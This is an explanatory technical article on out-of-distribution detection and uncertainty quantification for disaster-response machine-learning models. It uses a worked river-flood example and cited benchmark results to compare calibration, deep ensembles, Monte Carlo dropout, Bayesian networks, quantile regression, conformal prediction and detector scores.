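# Out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty quantification in disaster-response machine learning

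## What disaster models predict and how extreme events differ from their training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and uncertainty quantification are two ways of judging when to trust a machine-learning model, a program that finds statistical patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong each prediction may be, using a probability, a range or a spread. OOD detection flags inputs that differ from the examples the model learned from. Both matter in disaster response because forecasters, emergency managers and aid organisations now use such models to warn of storms and floods, spot fires and map damaged buildings, and the worst disasters tend to have the fewest precedents in their training data.

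### Warning, detection and mapping

Disaster models do one of three jobs. They warn before an event, detect it once it has begun, or map what it has done.

Disaster warnings can come seconds ahead for earthquakes, hours to days ahead for floods and hurricanes, and weeks to months ahead for droughts (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025, *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems*). Many of the longer warnings rely on weather forecasts. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses the current state of the global atmosphere and its state six hours earlier to predict its state six hours ahead, then reuses its output as input to forecast further ahead. To train the version that issues many forecasts of the same days, ECMWF used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and its own operational analyses from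 2016 to 2023. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a forecast model to give maps without gaps (Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025, *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather*). An operational analysis is a similar blend that a weather centre makes in real time as the starting point for its next forecast.

Google's river-flood warnings come from two models in sequence, which Hunt (2026) describes in *Ask a Scientist*. A hydrologic model uses weather and land conditions to forecast how much water will run through a river, and an inundation model uses that forecast to map the ground likely to flood. River gauges provide years of past water levels as training data. Cities have almost no comparable sensors for flash floods, so Google used the language model Gemini to extract flood events from news reports. *Introducing Groundsource*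 (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes the resulting archive of 2.6 million events since 2000 in more than 150 countries. In a sample checked by hand, 60% of the events had both the right place and the right time, and 82% were accurate enough to be useful. The archive is densest for 2020 to 2025 because more news went online in those years, so the places and times it records reflect news coverage as well as actual flooding.

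Detection models identify events in progress, often wildfires. Tracy's *How New Satellites and AI Are Transforming Wildfire Detection* describes cameras on towers and mountaintops that detect smoke by day and heat after dark. At Pano AI, one of the companies that run these cameras, a human analyst checks the images before an alert goes out. FireSat, a planned network of 50 satellites, is designed to detect fires from orbit. Its software will compare each new image with the previous thousand images of the same spot, according to Google Research's *FireSat* page.

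Training data for smoke detectors are unbalanced because fixed cameras record almost unlimited footage of ordinary days but very rarely capture the first minutes of a fire. Smoke in those minutes is thin and faint, and resembles cloud, haze, fog or dust. *Detecting Wildfire Smoke Onset from Fixed View Camera Networks* (Muksimova and Umirzakova, 2026) describes a system that makes use of this imbalance. It learns from fire-free footage how each camera's view normally changes, and treats a steady, coherent departure from that pattern as possible smoke. The system therefore looks for unfamiliar input, which in the other two tasks is mainly a reason to doubt the prediction.

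Mapping comes last, when responders need to know which streets were hit hardest. *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) pairs satellite images from before and after disasters and labels 850,736 buildings by degree of damage. Most damage models learn by comparing such pairs. Drones take much sharper pictures than satellites, and *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) assembles 21,716 building labels for drone images from ten past disasters. Other models map the extent of the event itself. The review *Image processing and AI techniques for climate change detection using remote sensing* describes flood maps made from radar and optical satellite images, and maps of burned ground made from optical and thermal ones.

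### Distribution shift

All these models depend on new cases resembling old ones. Statisticians define this resemblance precisely using a probability distribution, P(X, Y), which gives the chance of each combination of an input X (such as a satellite image) and a correct answer Y (such as the degree of damage). If the training data and the data in use follow the same distribution, a model's average error on the training data approaches its average error in use as the training sample grows. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call matching distributions the no-shift case. Distribution shift is any departure from it.

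A new disaster differs from a model's training data in several ways at once. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) list the differences their team encounters in *HASTE*, a report on Microsoft's damage-mapping platform: the "before" image may be years old or missing, the damage may look nothing like that in earlier events, and the sensor, resolution and viewing angle change from one response to the next. The platform is meant to avoid this problem by fitting a small new model to each scene, using buildings that an analyst labels at the time.

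In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between inputs and correct answers, P(Y | X), stays the same. A clear case occurred when ECMWF upgraded the system that produces its analyses. The new analyses were more accurate, but AIFS forecasts that started from them were worse (ECMWF, 2026). *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that errors in temperature near the ground increased by up to 20%. Further training on the new analyses removed most of the degradation. The physics of the atmosphere had not changed, but the new analyses differed from those AIFS had been trained on.

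Semantic shift occurs when an input belongs to a category that the training data did not contain. For example, a model that labels every pixel of an image as floodwater or dry land has no correct label for a mudslide. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) therefore holds that a model should make no prediction on such inputs. Semantic and covariate shift can also occur together, as when a mudslide appears in an image from a new satellite, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two independent axes.

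Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift more broadly, as any change in P(Y | X). This definition covers changes to flood defenses. If engineers raise a levee, the same rain and river level lead to a different flood, and no check on the inputs alone can reveal the change.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A drone photograph is OOD for a model trained on satellite images because each drone pixel covers 2 to 5 centimetres of ground, whereas each satellite pixel covers 30 to 50. OOD detection means flagging the photograph as different from the training data. OOD generalization means grading the damage in it correctly despite that difference, and a system can do either without the other.

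### Uncertainty, calibration and coverage

An invented example makes the remaining terms easier to follow. A town lies on a river, behind an embankment 5 metres high. A gauge has recorded the river's daily peak for 40 years, and the highest reading is 4.6 metres. Each evening, a model uses the past three days' upstream rainfall, the wetness of the soil and the current river level to forecast the next day's peak. It also gives a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten.

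Some of the uncertainty in that forecast is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance in the world. A thunderstorm may stall over the valley tonight or pass it by, and a longer record of the same three inputs would not show which will happen. The forecast also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. If the river has passed 4 metres only three times in 40 years, the model has little data on how the river responds to heavy rain, and data from more floods would reduce this uncertainty.

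Whether uncertainty is aleatoric (due to chance) or epistemic (due to missing knowledge) depends on which inputs and model the analyst has chosen. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until someone measures the coin's physical state well enough to predict how it lands. In the town, a weather radar that tracks the thunderstorm would similarly make part of the evening's uncertainty epistemic instead of aleatoric.

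Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When the model gives a 20% chance that the river will pass 3 metres, the river should pass 3 metres on about one in five of those days. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated range, so the town's 90% ranges should contain the actual peak on about 90 days out of 100. Both measures are averages over many days, and floods are a tiny part of the average. Over forty years, or about 14,600 days, missing all three of the big floods would lower a model's coverage by about 0.02 percentage points.

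### Three senses of "extreme"

People call an event extreme for different reasons, and the reasons pose different problems for a model.

Some events are rare in the training data, such as the town's three floods above 4 metres. The model has very few examples of them and can neglect them while fitting the ordinary days well. Rarity does not imply a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outliers, which may simply lie in a sparse part of the training distribution, from inputs that come from another distribution.

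An event may also lie beyond the range of the training data, as a 5.2-metre flood would in the town. Climate scientists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but absent from the historical record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) generate gray swan storms artificially for uses including emergency planning. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, divide gray swans by geography. A regional gray swan is stronger than anything in the training data for its own area, but the data for other places include storms of the same type that are at least as strong. A global gray swan is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the data.

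Sun and colleagues label a case OOD when at least one model input or output exceeds every value in the training data for that location. This test is narrower than the statistical definition, and the two can disagree because a value can break the record without any shift in the distribution. For example, a flood might have a 1-in-100 chance of happening in any year. If the years are independent, the chance that a 40-year record contains no such flood is 0.99^40, or about 67%, even if the river has not changed.

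Whether an event falls outside the range therefore depends on how far back the data go. The Ahr, a tributary of the Rhine, flooded severely in 2021, but Kelder and colleagues note that it also had extreme floods in 1804 and 1910. Oxford's wettest month in more than 250 years of records is still September 1774, which was about 15% wetter than any other. Training data that begin in 1979 include none of these earlier events. Climate warming can also shift the distribution, so a record-breaking event may reflect a short dataset, a changed climate or both, and one event is seldom enough to tell how much each contributed.

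The third possibility is a new kind of event, which can occur even if no measurement is unusually large. Kelder and colleagues describe the floods in southwestern Nepal in October 2021, which came after the usual monsoon season and for which the warning systems were unprepared. Their timing was unusual regardless of the water's height. A dam breach is another case, because the rain of the past three days does not explain the flood, and the relation a flood model has learned between rain and river no longer holds.

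### Uncertain answers and unfamiliar inputs

The town needs two safeguards. An uncertainty estimate measures how far off tomorrow's forecast may be, while an OOD flag marks whether the inputs (this evening's rain, soil and river level) are unlike those of the past 40 years. High uncertainty and an OOD flag often occur together, but they don't have to.

On a March evening, 30 millimetres of rain have fallen upstream, the soil is damp and the river stands at 2.1 metres, as on hundreds of spring evenings in the record. The model forecasts a peak of 3.0 metres, with a range from 2.6 to 3.5. Overnight a storm stalls over the valley, and the river overtops the embankment and reaches 5.2 metres, higher than any earlier peak. The OOD detector correctly raises no flag, because the input resembles earlier ones. Only a forecast range with a much higher upper end could have given warning of the flood.

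The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 brought nearly twice the 12-hour rainfall of any earlier storm in that area's training data. Yet Sun and colleagues found that the pressure patterns were well within the usual range, and that the wind and humidity near the ground were high but not individually unprecedented. Only their combination, an unusually strong flow of moisture from the south, was new to the region. A detector that checks each variable separately would not have flagged these inputs, but one that checks combinations might have. Hakim and Agrawal similarly showed that small changes to Hurricane Fiona's starting conditions in a weather model could make it strike the US East Coast. The real storm moved north over the Atlantic in 2022.

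A forecast can be accurate even when its input is unlike the training data. After the driest summer in the town's history, the soil is drier than on any day in the record, and the detector correctly flags the input. The model forecasts a peak of 0.7 metres, and the river peaks at 0.7 metres, because soil moisture hardly affects the peak when there is no rain and the river is low. Forecasters who discarded every flagged forecast would lose this accurate one.

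A model can also predict a wide range under familiar conditions. When there are thunderstorms and the river is already high, a range of 2.5 to 4.8 metres may be the best possible prediction, and its width does not mean that the input is unusual. Li and colleagues describe the same mismatch between uncertainty and unfamiliarity in image classifiers. A picture from a familiar category can be ambiguous, while a model trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the picture contains features that distinguish the two animals.

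A flood forecast is most dangerous for a town when conditions fall far outside the training data but the model still reports a narrow range. Suppose rain upstream reaches twice the highest amount on record, and a model trained on 40 years of data predicts a river level of 4.5 metres, plus or minus 20 centimetres. The model learned the width of that range from the same 40 years, which contain no evidence about such rain. An out-of-distribution (OOD) flag is useful here because it does not rely on the model's own confidence. However, it would miss a flood caused by a failed dam gate upstream on a dry night, because the model's inputs would be ordinary. The forecast range would also be narrow, so the town would have to learn of the flood from someone at the dam.

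## How a model estimates its own uncertainty

The town's model gave a margin of 20 centimetres for a forecast based on twice the record rainfall. The standard methods for calculating such a margin measure different things. Quantile regression measures how widely past outcomes scattered, a deep ensemble measures how far several versions of a model differ, and split conformal prediction measures how wrong the model was on past cases outside its training data. These methods also need very different amounts of computing per forecast, which matters to a drone crew working from a laptop after a hurricane has cut the power.

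### Softmax probabilities and temperature scaling

A damage classifier computes a raw score for each category, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_k is the score for category k and there are K categories, the probability of category k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Scores of 4 for "undamaged", 2 for "damaged" and 1 for "destroyed" give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

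Softmax adds almost no computation to a prediction. Its probabilities mostly capture aleatoric uncertainty, because training pushes them toward the share of similar images that had each label. They contain little information about how unfamiliar an image is. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −6, −8 and −9 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, even if the low scores mean the image fits no category well. A model can therefore label a photograph of a mudslide "undamaged" with a probability of 84%.

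Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks are often overconfident and that temperature scaling largely corrects this on familiar data, according to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026). Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, T, before softmax. With T = 2, the probabilities in the example become 63%, 23% and 14%. Researchers choose the T that gives the correct labels the highest overall probability on labelled images that the model did not train on. Dividing by T never changes which score is largest, so the predicted category stays the same, and the method adds only one division per score.

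The weakness of temperature scaling is that it uses the same temperature, T, for all inputs. If clear images need a T of 2 and cloudy ones need a T of 5, a model calibrated on clear images will use 2 for both.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, often five, that share a design and a training set. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order, so training leads it to a different solution. All the networks fit the familiar cases, but nothing forces their predictions to match where the data are thin. The spread between them therefore serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. For categories, the ensemble's probability is the average over its M members:

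p(y | x) = (1/M) × [p_1(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)]

For a quantity such as a river level, each ensemble member usually predicts a mean and a variance. The ensemble's total variance is the average of the members' variances, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which represents epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the town trains five networks, and each estimates that the river's peak varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. On a wet evening, they forecast peaks of 4.4, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 4.6 metres. The total variance is 0.09 from random variation plus 0.004 from disagreement between the networks, and the 90% range runs from 4.0 to 5.0 metres. Under record rain, the same networks forecast 3.9, 4.3, 4.8, 5.2 and 5.8 metres. The total variance is then 0.09 + 0.444, and the range runs from 3.6 to 6.0 metres, which includes the top of the embankment.

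The networks' forecasts can also be close together and wrong. If the river gauge read 30 centimetres too low during all three big floods, all five networks learned from the same faulty readings. Their forecasts of high water will be too low by about the same amount, so the spread between them will not reveal the error. *Position* (2025) reproduces this effect with artificial data that contain almost no noise. When the networks' average prediction was systematically off, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty stayed low, and the error showed up as aleatoric uncertainty, as if it were random noise.

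An ensemble also misses the uncertainty due to which data happened to be available. Another 40 years on the same river would have brought different floods and produced a different model, but all five networks learn from the same three floods. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates this uncertainty from the uncertainty due to randomness in training, and shows that a deep ensemble captures only the latter. In the paper's experiments, randomness in training accounted for the larger share, which may explain why ensembles work as well as they do.

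Sometimes the members of an ensemble barely differ. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in networks that learn from linked points, such as sensors along a road. Networks with different weights computed nearly the same function. When the inputs shifted and errors grew, their predictions still matched, and the ensemble improved on a single network's probability score by less than 3%.

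An ensemble of five networks takes five times the training, memory and run time of one network, and the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) finds diminishing returns beyond five. The extra networks also improve the predictions themselves. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), an ensemble of three large image classifiers was right on 82.2% of test images, compared with 80.7% for a single classifier.

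Methods that approximate an ensemble with less memory or computation can lose the disagreement between members that makes it useful. BatchEnsemble stores one set of weights and gives each member only a small adjustment to it. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* that its members made nearly identical predictions even on badly corrupted images, and that its calibration was close to a single network's. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) describes a more promising shortcut, which trains one network to predict how much an ensemble's members would differ, without building the ensemble. It needs a single pass, and on small pictures of clothing, digits and letters it flagged unfamiliar images about as well as real ensembles did.

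### Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian networks

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times and uses the spread of the answers to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The user trains and stores only one network, but a forecast may take 100 passes instead of one.

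The networks sampled by Monte Carlo dropout share most of their weights, so their predictions vary around a single solution, whereas a deep ensemble can contain several different solutions. According to the survey, Monte Carlo dropout underestimates uncertainty on OOD inputs, and its results depend on the dropout rate.

Dropout can do better than an ensemble whose members have converged. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) compares the two on simulated data with three degrees of shift, using the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error (1 means the rankings match perfectly, 0 means they are uncorrelated). The ensemble's correlation fell from 0.83 under strong shift to 0.04 under mild shift, while dropout's was 0.45 and 0.42.

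Monte Carlo dropout is a rough version of a Bayesian neural network, which replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. The method begins with a prior, p(θ), which says how plausible each set of weights θ is before training. The training data D then update it, by Bayes' theorem, to a posterior, p(θ | D), which favours weights that explain the data well. The forecast for a new input x is an average over all possible networks, weighted by the posterior. Since nobody can compute that average exactly, the software draws N sets of weights from the posterior and averages their predictions:

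p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/N) × [p(y | x, θ_1) + … + p(y | x, θ_N)]

The average of the predictions from N sampled networks approximates the posterior predictive distribution. Differences between the networks' predictions represent epistemic uncertainty, and the spread within each network's prediction represents aleatoric uncertainty.

The posterior of a network with millions of weights is too complicated to compute. Variational inference approximates it with a simpler distribution, typically a separate bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts the centre and width of each curve to bring this distribution as close to the true posterior as its simple shape allows.

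In *BayeSiamMTL*, Hertel, Wani and colleagues measured how much this adds to the size and computing of a model that grades building damage. They made only the part that grades damage Bayesian and kept the part that finds buildings as an ordinary network. The number of parameters rose from 2.7 million to 3.3 million, and one pass over a small image tile took about a fifth more computing. The accuracy of the damage grades settled after seven samples, which is enough for a responder who wants only the map, but the probabilities took 82 samples to settle. Running the whole network 82 times would take about 100 times the computing of one pass of the ordinary version, though running the non-Bayesian part only once can save some of that.

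Bayesian neural networks can also be overconfident on inputs far from the training data. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, point out that the posterior is fixed before a new input arrives, so a distant input widens the forecast range only if the sampled networks happen to differ there. They propose letting the prior depend on the new input as well. On small networks and linear models, their method matched or beat three other distance-aware methods, though the tests on real data compared the accuracy of the predictions, not the quality of the ranges.

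### Quantile regression

Quantile regression trains a model to predict the ends of the range directly. The 95% quantile of tomorrow's peak is the level that the river should exceed on only 5% of comparable days. The training loss for this quantile is 0.95 for each metre by which the river exceeds the prediction and 0.05 for each metre by which it falls short. This loss penalizes an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the predictions rise until only about 5% of outcomes lie above them. A second output, trained with the penalties reversed, predicts the 5% quantile, and the two together form a 90% range.

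One network can produce both ends of the range in a single pass, so the method takes little compute. The range widens on thunderstorm evenings because past outcomes on such evenings varied more. But it captures only aleatoric uncertainty, and the model does not measure whether the relation it learned between rain and river still holds.

A model's estimate of its own uncertainty can fail on cases unlike its training data. This is easiest to see in models built from decision trees, which sort past cases into groups by thresholds (such as rain above 50 millimetres) and predict from the group a new case falls into. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, trained such models to predict the heating needs of simulated buildings with a glazing ratio of up to 25%, then tested them on buildings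 with 40%. Two of the models kept predicting the average they had learned at 25%, 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, although the true average had risen to 25.4. The uncertainty ranges of the tree-based models contained the true value in only 2% to 4% of cases. A flood model of the same kind would make the same prediction for twice the record rainfall as for the record itself.

### Split conformal prediction

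Split conformal prediction works with any trained model. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) sets out the procedure. It uses a calibration set of past cases left out of the model's training. The model predicts each calibration case, and the user sorts the errors by size, from smallest to largest. With n errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the method takes the error at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The range for a new case is the model's forecast plus or minus that error.

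Suppose the town has 19 days in its calibration set and wants 90% coverage. The range uses the 18th smallest error, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest errors were 0.36, 0.42 and 0.70 metres, the 18th smallest is 0.42, and a forecast of 3.0 metres gets a range from 2.58 to 3.42 metres.

The number 18 comes from ranking tomorrow's error with the 19 old ones. If nothing sets tomorrow apart, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so it has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of being among the smallest 18. This holds regardless of how good the model is or how its errors are distributed, though a bad model gets wide ranges.

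Conformal prediction depends on exchangeability, the condition that nothing sets the new case apart from the calibration cases. If someone wrote the 20 errors, including tomorrow's, on cards and shuffled them, nobody should be able to do better than chance at picking out tomorrow's. A day of record rain breaks the condition because its error is likely to be larger than the others.

Exchangeability can fail because of how the data are split, even without unusual weather. Lawal and colleagues calibrated a model that predicts how long jet engines will last, using repeated measurements from each engine. When they split the data at random, measurements from the same engine ended up in both the training and calibration sets, which made the calibration errors too small. The 95% ranges from split conformal prediction then covered 90% of measurements from new engines, compared with 96% when each engine's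 measurements were kept together. A damage model has the same problem if buildings from one hurricane appear in both sets, since its errors on the next hurricane will probably be larger.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the town might have had. By a formula from Pasche and colleagues, about one in twelve sets of 19 days gives ranges that cover less than 80% of future days, even when exchangeability holds. With 1,000 days, coverage rarely strays more than two percentage points from 90%. Very high targets also need many errors. At 99%, the rule uses the 20th smallest error, which doesn't exist when there are only 19, so the range becomes infinite.

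Calibration requires one prediction per stored case, and each new range then takes one addition and one subtraction. The method does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because it uses only the total size of past errors. In its basic form, it also gives every day's range the same width, which is too wide in a dry summer and too narrow in a storm. Conformalized quantile regression fixes part of this. It starts from the two quantiles of the previous method, measures how far past outcomes fell outside or inside them, and widens or narrows every range by one fixed amount.

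### Tests on shifted images

Researchers test these methods by deliberately shifting the data, for example by adding fog, blur or noise to images that a model classifies well. Later tests followed the approach of a 2019 benchmark, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* In it, Ovadia and colleagues found that once the data had shifted, ensembles gave more reliable uncertainty estimates than calibration after training, such as temperature scaling.

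Newer tests often measure the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group predictions by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and average the differences. If a model is 90% confident on a group of images and right on 60% of them, the difference for that group is 30 percentage points.

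Zamyatin and colleagues followed the 2019 protocol with small photographs of animals and vehicles. On clean pictures, the calibration error was 3.4 points for a single network, 2.1 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.7 for a deep ensemble. On the most heavily corrupted pictures, it rose to 32, 25 and 21 points. The ensemble still had the lowest error, but that error was about 30 times higher than on clean pictures, and all three methods classified fewer than 60% of these corrupted pictures correctly.

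Pretraining on much more data can greatly reduce calibration error on corrupted images. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), ensembles of networks trained from scratch on small photographs had calibration errors above 16 points under corruption. Ensembles of a larger, pretrained network had errors of about 1 to 2 points on a different set of corrupted photographs, while a single network's error rose from 4 to 10 points.

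Results on satellite images are less encouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) attached a small classifier to each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. Nearly all the encoders were pretrained. They then simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. On clear images the average calibration error was 3 to 4 points. Under the third level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and the calibration error of the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images rose to 40 points. Temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen on clear images, left it at 40.

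Ensembles helped somewhat under heavy cloud, but under the heaviest cloud, one encoder's ensemble was worse calibrated than its single classifier. The ensemble's five members were small classifiers on top of the same encoder, so any distortion in the encoder's features probably reached them all. The result is therefore a weaker test of full deep ensembles, but it matches the low-compute way many users build satellite models. A Gaussian process, which uses a distribution over possible functions instead of a single fitted one, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence, a common safeguard, stopped improving accuracy as the corruption worsened, because many wrong answers had high confidence.

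For image classification, split conformal prediction gives a set of possible categories instead of a range, and the sets fail in a similar way. In *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), sets calibrated on clean photographs contained the right category for 84% of photographs with a moderate change in brightness, but for only 5% with the most severe change in contrast. In the contrast case, 76% of the sets were empty, which a user can at least recognize as a sign of trouble, unlike a confident wrong label.

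Some newer versions of conformal prediction assume a maximum size of distribution shift and enlarge the prediction sets to allow for it. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that these versions had higher coverage than the basic method on corrupted photographs. Their coverage still fell as the corruption increased, and the user has to guess the size of the shift in advance.

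### Tests on shifted measurements

Lawal and colleagues studied problems closer to forecasting quantities such as river levels. They compared 12 methods on seven engineering data sets, including concrete strength, power-plant output and air-quality sensor readings. The target coverage was 95% for every method. They tested each method on a random sample of familiar cases, on a mild shift that made one kind of case more common, and on a severe shift. In five data sets the severe shift went beyond the training range, for example to hotter days than any in the training data. The table gives the average coverage of seven of the methods.

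| Method | Familiar cases | Mild shift | Worst subgroup under mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Quantile regression network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
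| Weighted conformalized quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 (few cases answered) |

On familiar cases, most methods come close to their target coverage. Under mild shift, average coverage still looks acceptable, but coverage in the worst subgroup is up to 10 points lower. Under severe shift, the 11 methods that always return a finite range cover between 40% and 75% of cases on average. A conformal version of the Gaussian process has the highest coverage of these because its ranges become very wide. In one data set, a plain Gaussian process with a standard setting covered every case, but its ranges were twice as wide as the full span of the true values.

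No method was reliably best under severe shift. A statistical test found no consistent ranking, although with only seven data sets it could have missed a modest difference. Tuning settings that improved the ranges on familiar data also tended to improve them under mild shift, but not under severe shift.

The deep ensemble's ranges were too narrow under severe shift, but they were usually wider where the errors were larger, with a typical rank correlation of 0.65. A team with a few analysts could therefore use them to decide which cases to check first, even though it could not trust the stated 95% coverage. Split conformal prediction cannot rank cases this way because all its ranges have the same width.

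The air-quality sensor is the study's only field deployment over time. The models were trained on data up to the end of November and then ran through the winter. The inputs mostly stayed within their earlier range, but the relation between the sensor's signal and the true carbon monoxide concentration changed. From December to March, conformalized quantile regression covered between 86% and 93% of hours in each month, while the Gaussian process covered only 69% to 74%. Both had covered at least 93% before December, so the earlier results gave no sign of the drop. Raising a levee would similarly change the relation between a flood model's inputs and the actual flooding.

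Most of the data sets are small, and three come from simulators, so the exact figures may not apply to a global weather model or a damage classifier. Those models still share the cause of the failure, which is that errors on familiar cases give no information about how large errors will be in conditions the data never covered.

The weighted method in the last row of the table is the only one that responds to this by giving no answer. It gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one, and returns an infinite range when there are too few of them. Under severe shift it returned an infinite range for 85% of cases on average, and for 98% in the five data sets that went beyond the training range. Its finite ranges can still be wrong. On concrete older than any in the training data, it gave a finite range for only 3% of cases, and a third of those ranges missed the true strength.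 An infinite range also leaves the decision open, so Lawal and colleagues recommend choosing a fallback in advance, such as a cautious default, an expert review or an extra measurement.

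## How unfamiliar inputs are flagged, and how detectors do in controlled tests

The weighted conformal method returned an infinite range whenever too few past cases resembled the new one. An OOD detector makes a similar comparison but outputs a flag instead of a range. Most detectors require no change to the model because they use numbers that a trained network already computes.

### Scores and thresholds

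A detector gives each input a score, which should be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, and flags every input that scores above a threshold. Users normally set the threshold with familiar data alone, since they have no examples of future disasters. For example, they could score 1,000 familiar images that the model did not train on, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and put the threshold just above the 950th. The detector would then flag about 5% of familiar images, but this procedure does not control how many unfamiliar images it would catch.

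The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier gives to its top category. Subtracting it from 1 gives a measure of unfamiliarity:

1 − max_k p_k

A building labelled "undamaged" with a probability of 84% scores 0.16 (1 − 0.84). A mudslide that fits no category can also score 0.16, because raw scores of −6, −8 and −9 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, as the previous section showed.

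The energy score avoids this problem by using the raw scores directly:

E(x) = −log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

An image with raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 has an energy of −4.2, while one with raw scores of −6, −8 and −9 has an energy of 5.8, so a threshold can separate them.

Both formulas depend only on the network's final scores, of which a damage classifier may have just three or four. One layer earlier, the network computes a much longer list of numbers, often several hundred, called features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features, e(x), lie from the average features of each training category, μ_c, and keeps the distance to the nearest category:

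D(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies in the training data and which features vary together. Dividing by it makes an unusual combination of values count as distant even if each value is ordinary. Suppose the town's soil wetness and river level usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. If these are the only two features, the formula gives 2.4 when both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, but 45 when the soil is 1.5 above and the river 1.5 below. The Dubai storm was unusual in this way because only the combination of its winds and humidity was new to the region.

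The Mahalanobis distance works best if each category's features form a roughly bell-shaped cloud. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, examined the part of the features not explained by the main directions of variation. It was close to bell-shaped in some image classifiers and had much heavier tails in others. A common alternative is the distance to the k-th nearest training example, which does not depend on an assumed shape but requires storing features from the training set.

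A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, without any categories. Its score is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density the model assigns to the input, so rare inputs score high. Zhang and Wischik note in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that this score has failed with deep networks, although it seems the most direct measure of unfamiliarity. Part of the reason is that, by Bayes' theorem, the probability that x comes from another distribution depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and the generative model supplies only the denominator.

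Li and colleagues use an example with a single measurement to show that a worse model of familiar data can be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives high unfamiliarity scores to values far from 0 in either direction, even though very low values are almost always familiar. It ranks a random unfamiliar value above a random familiar one 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives higher scores to higher values and reaches 92%, the best any method can do here.

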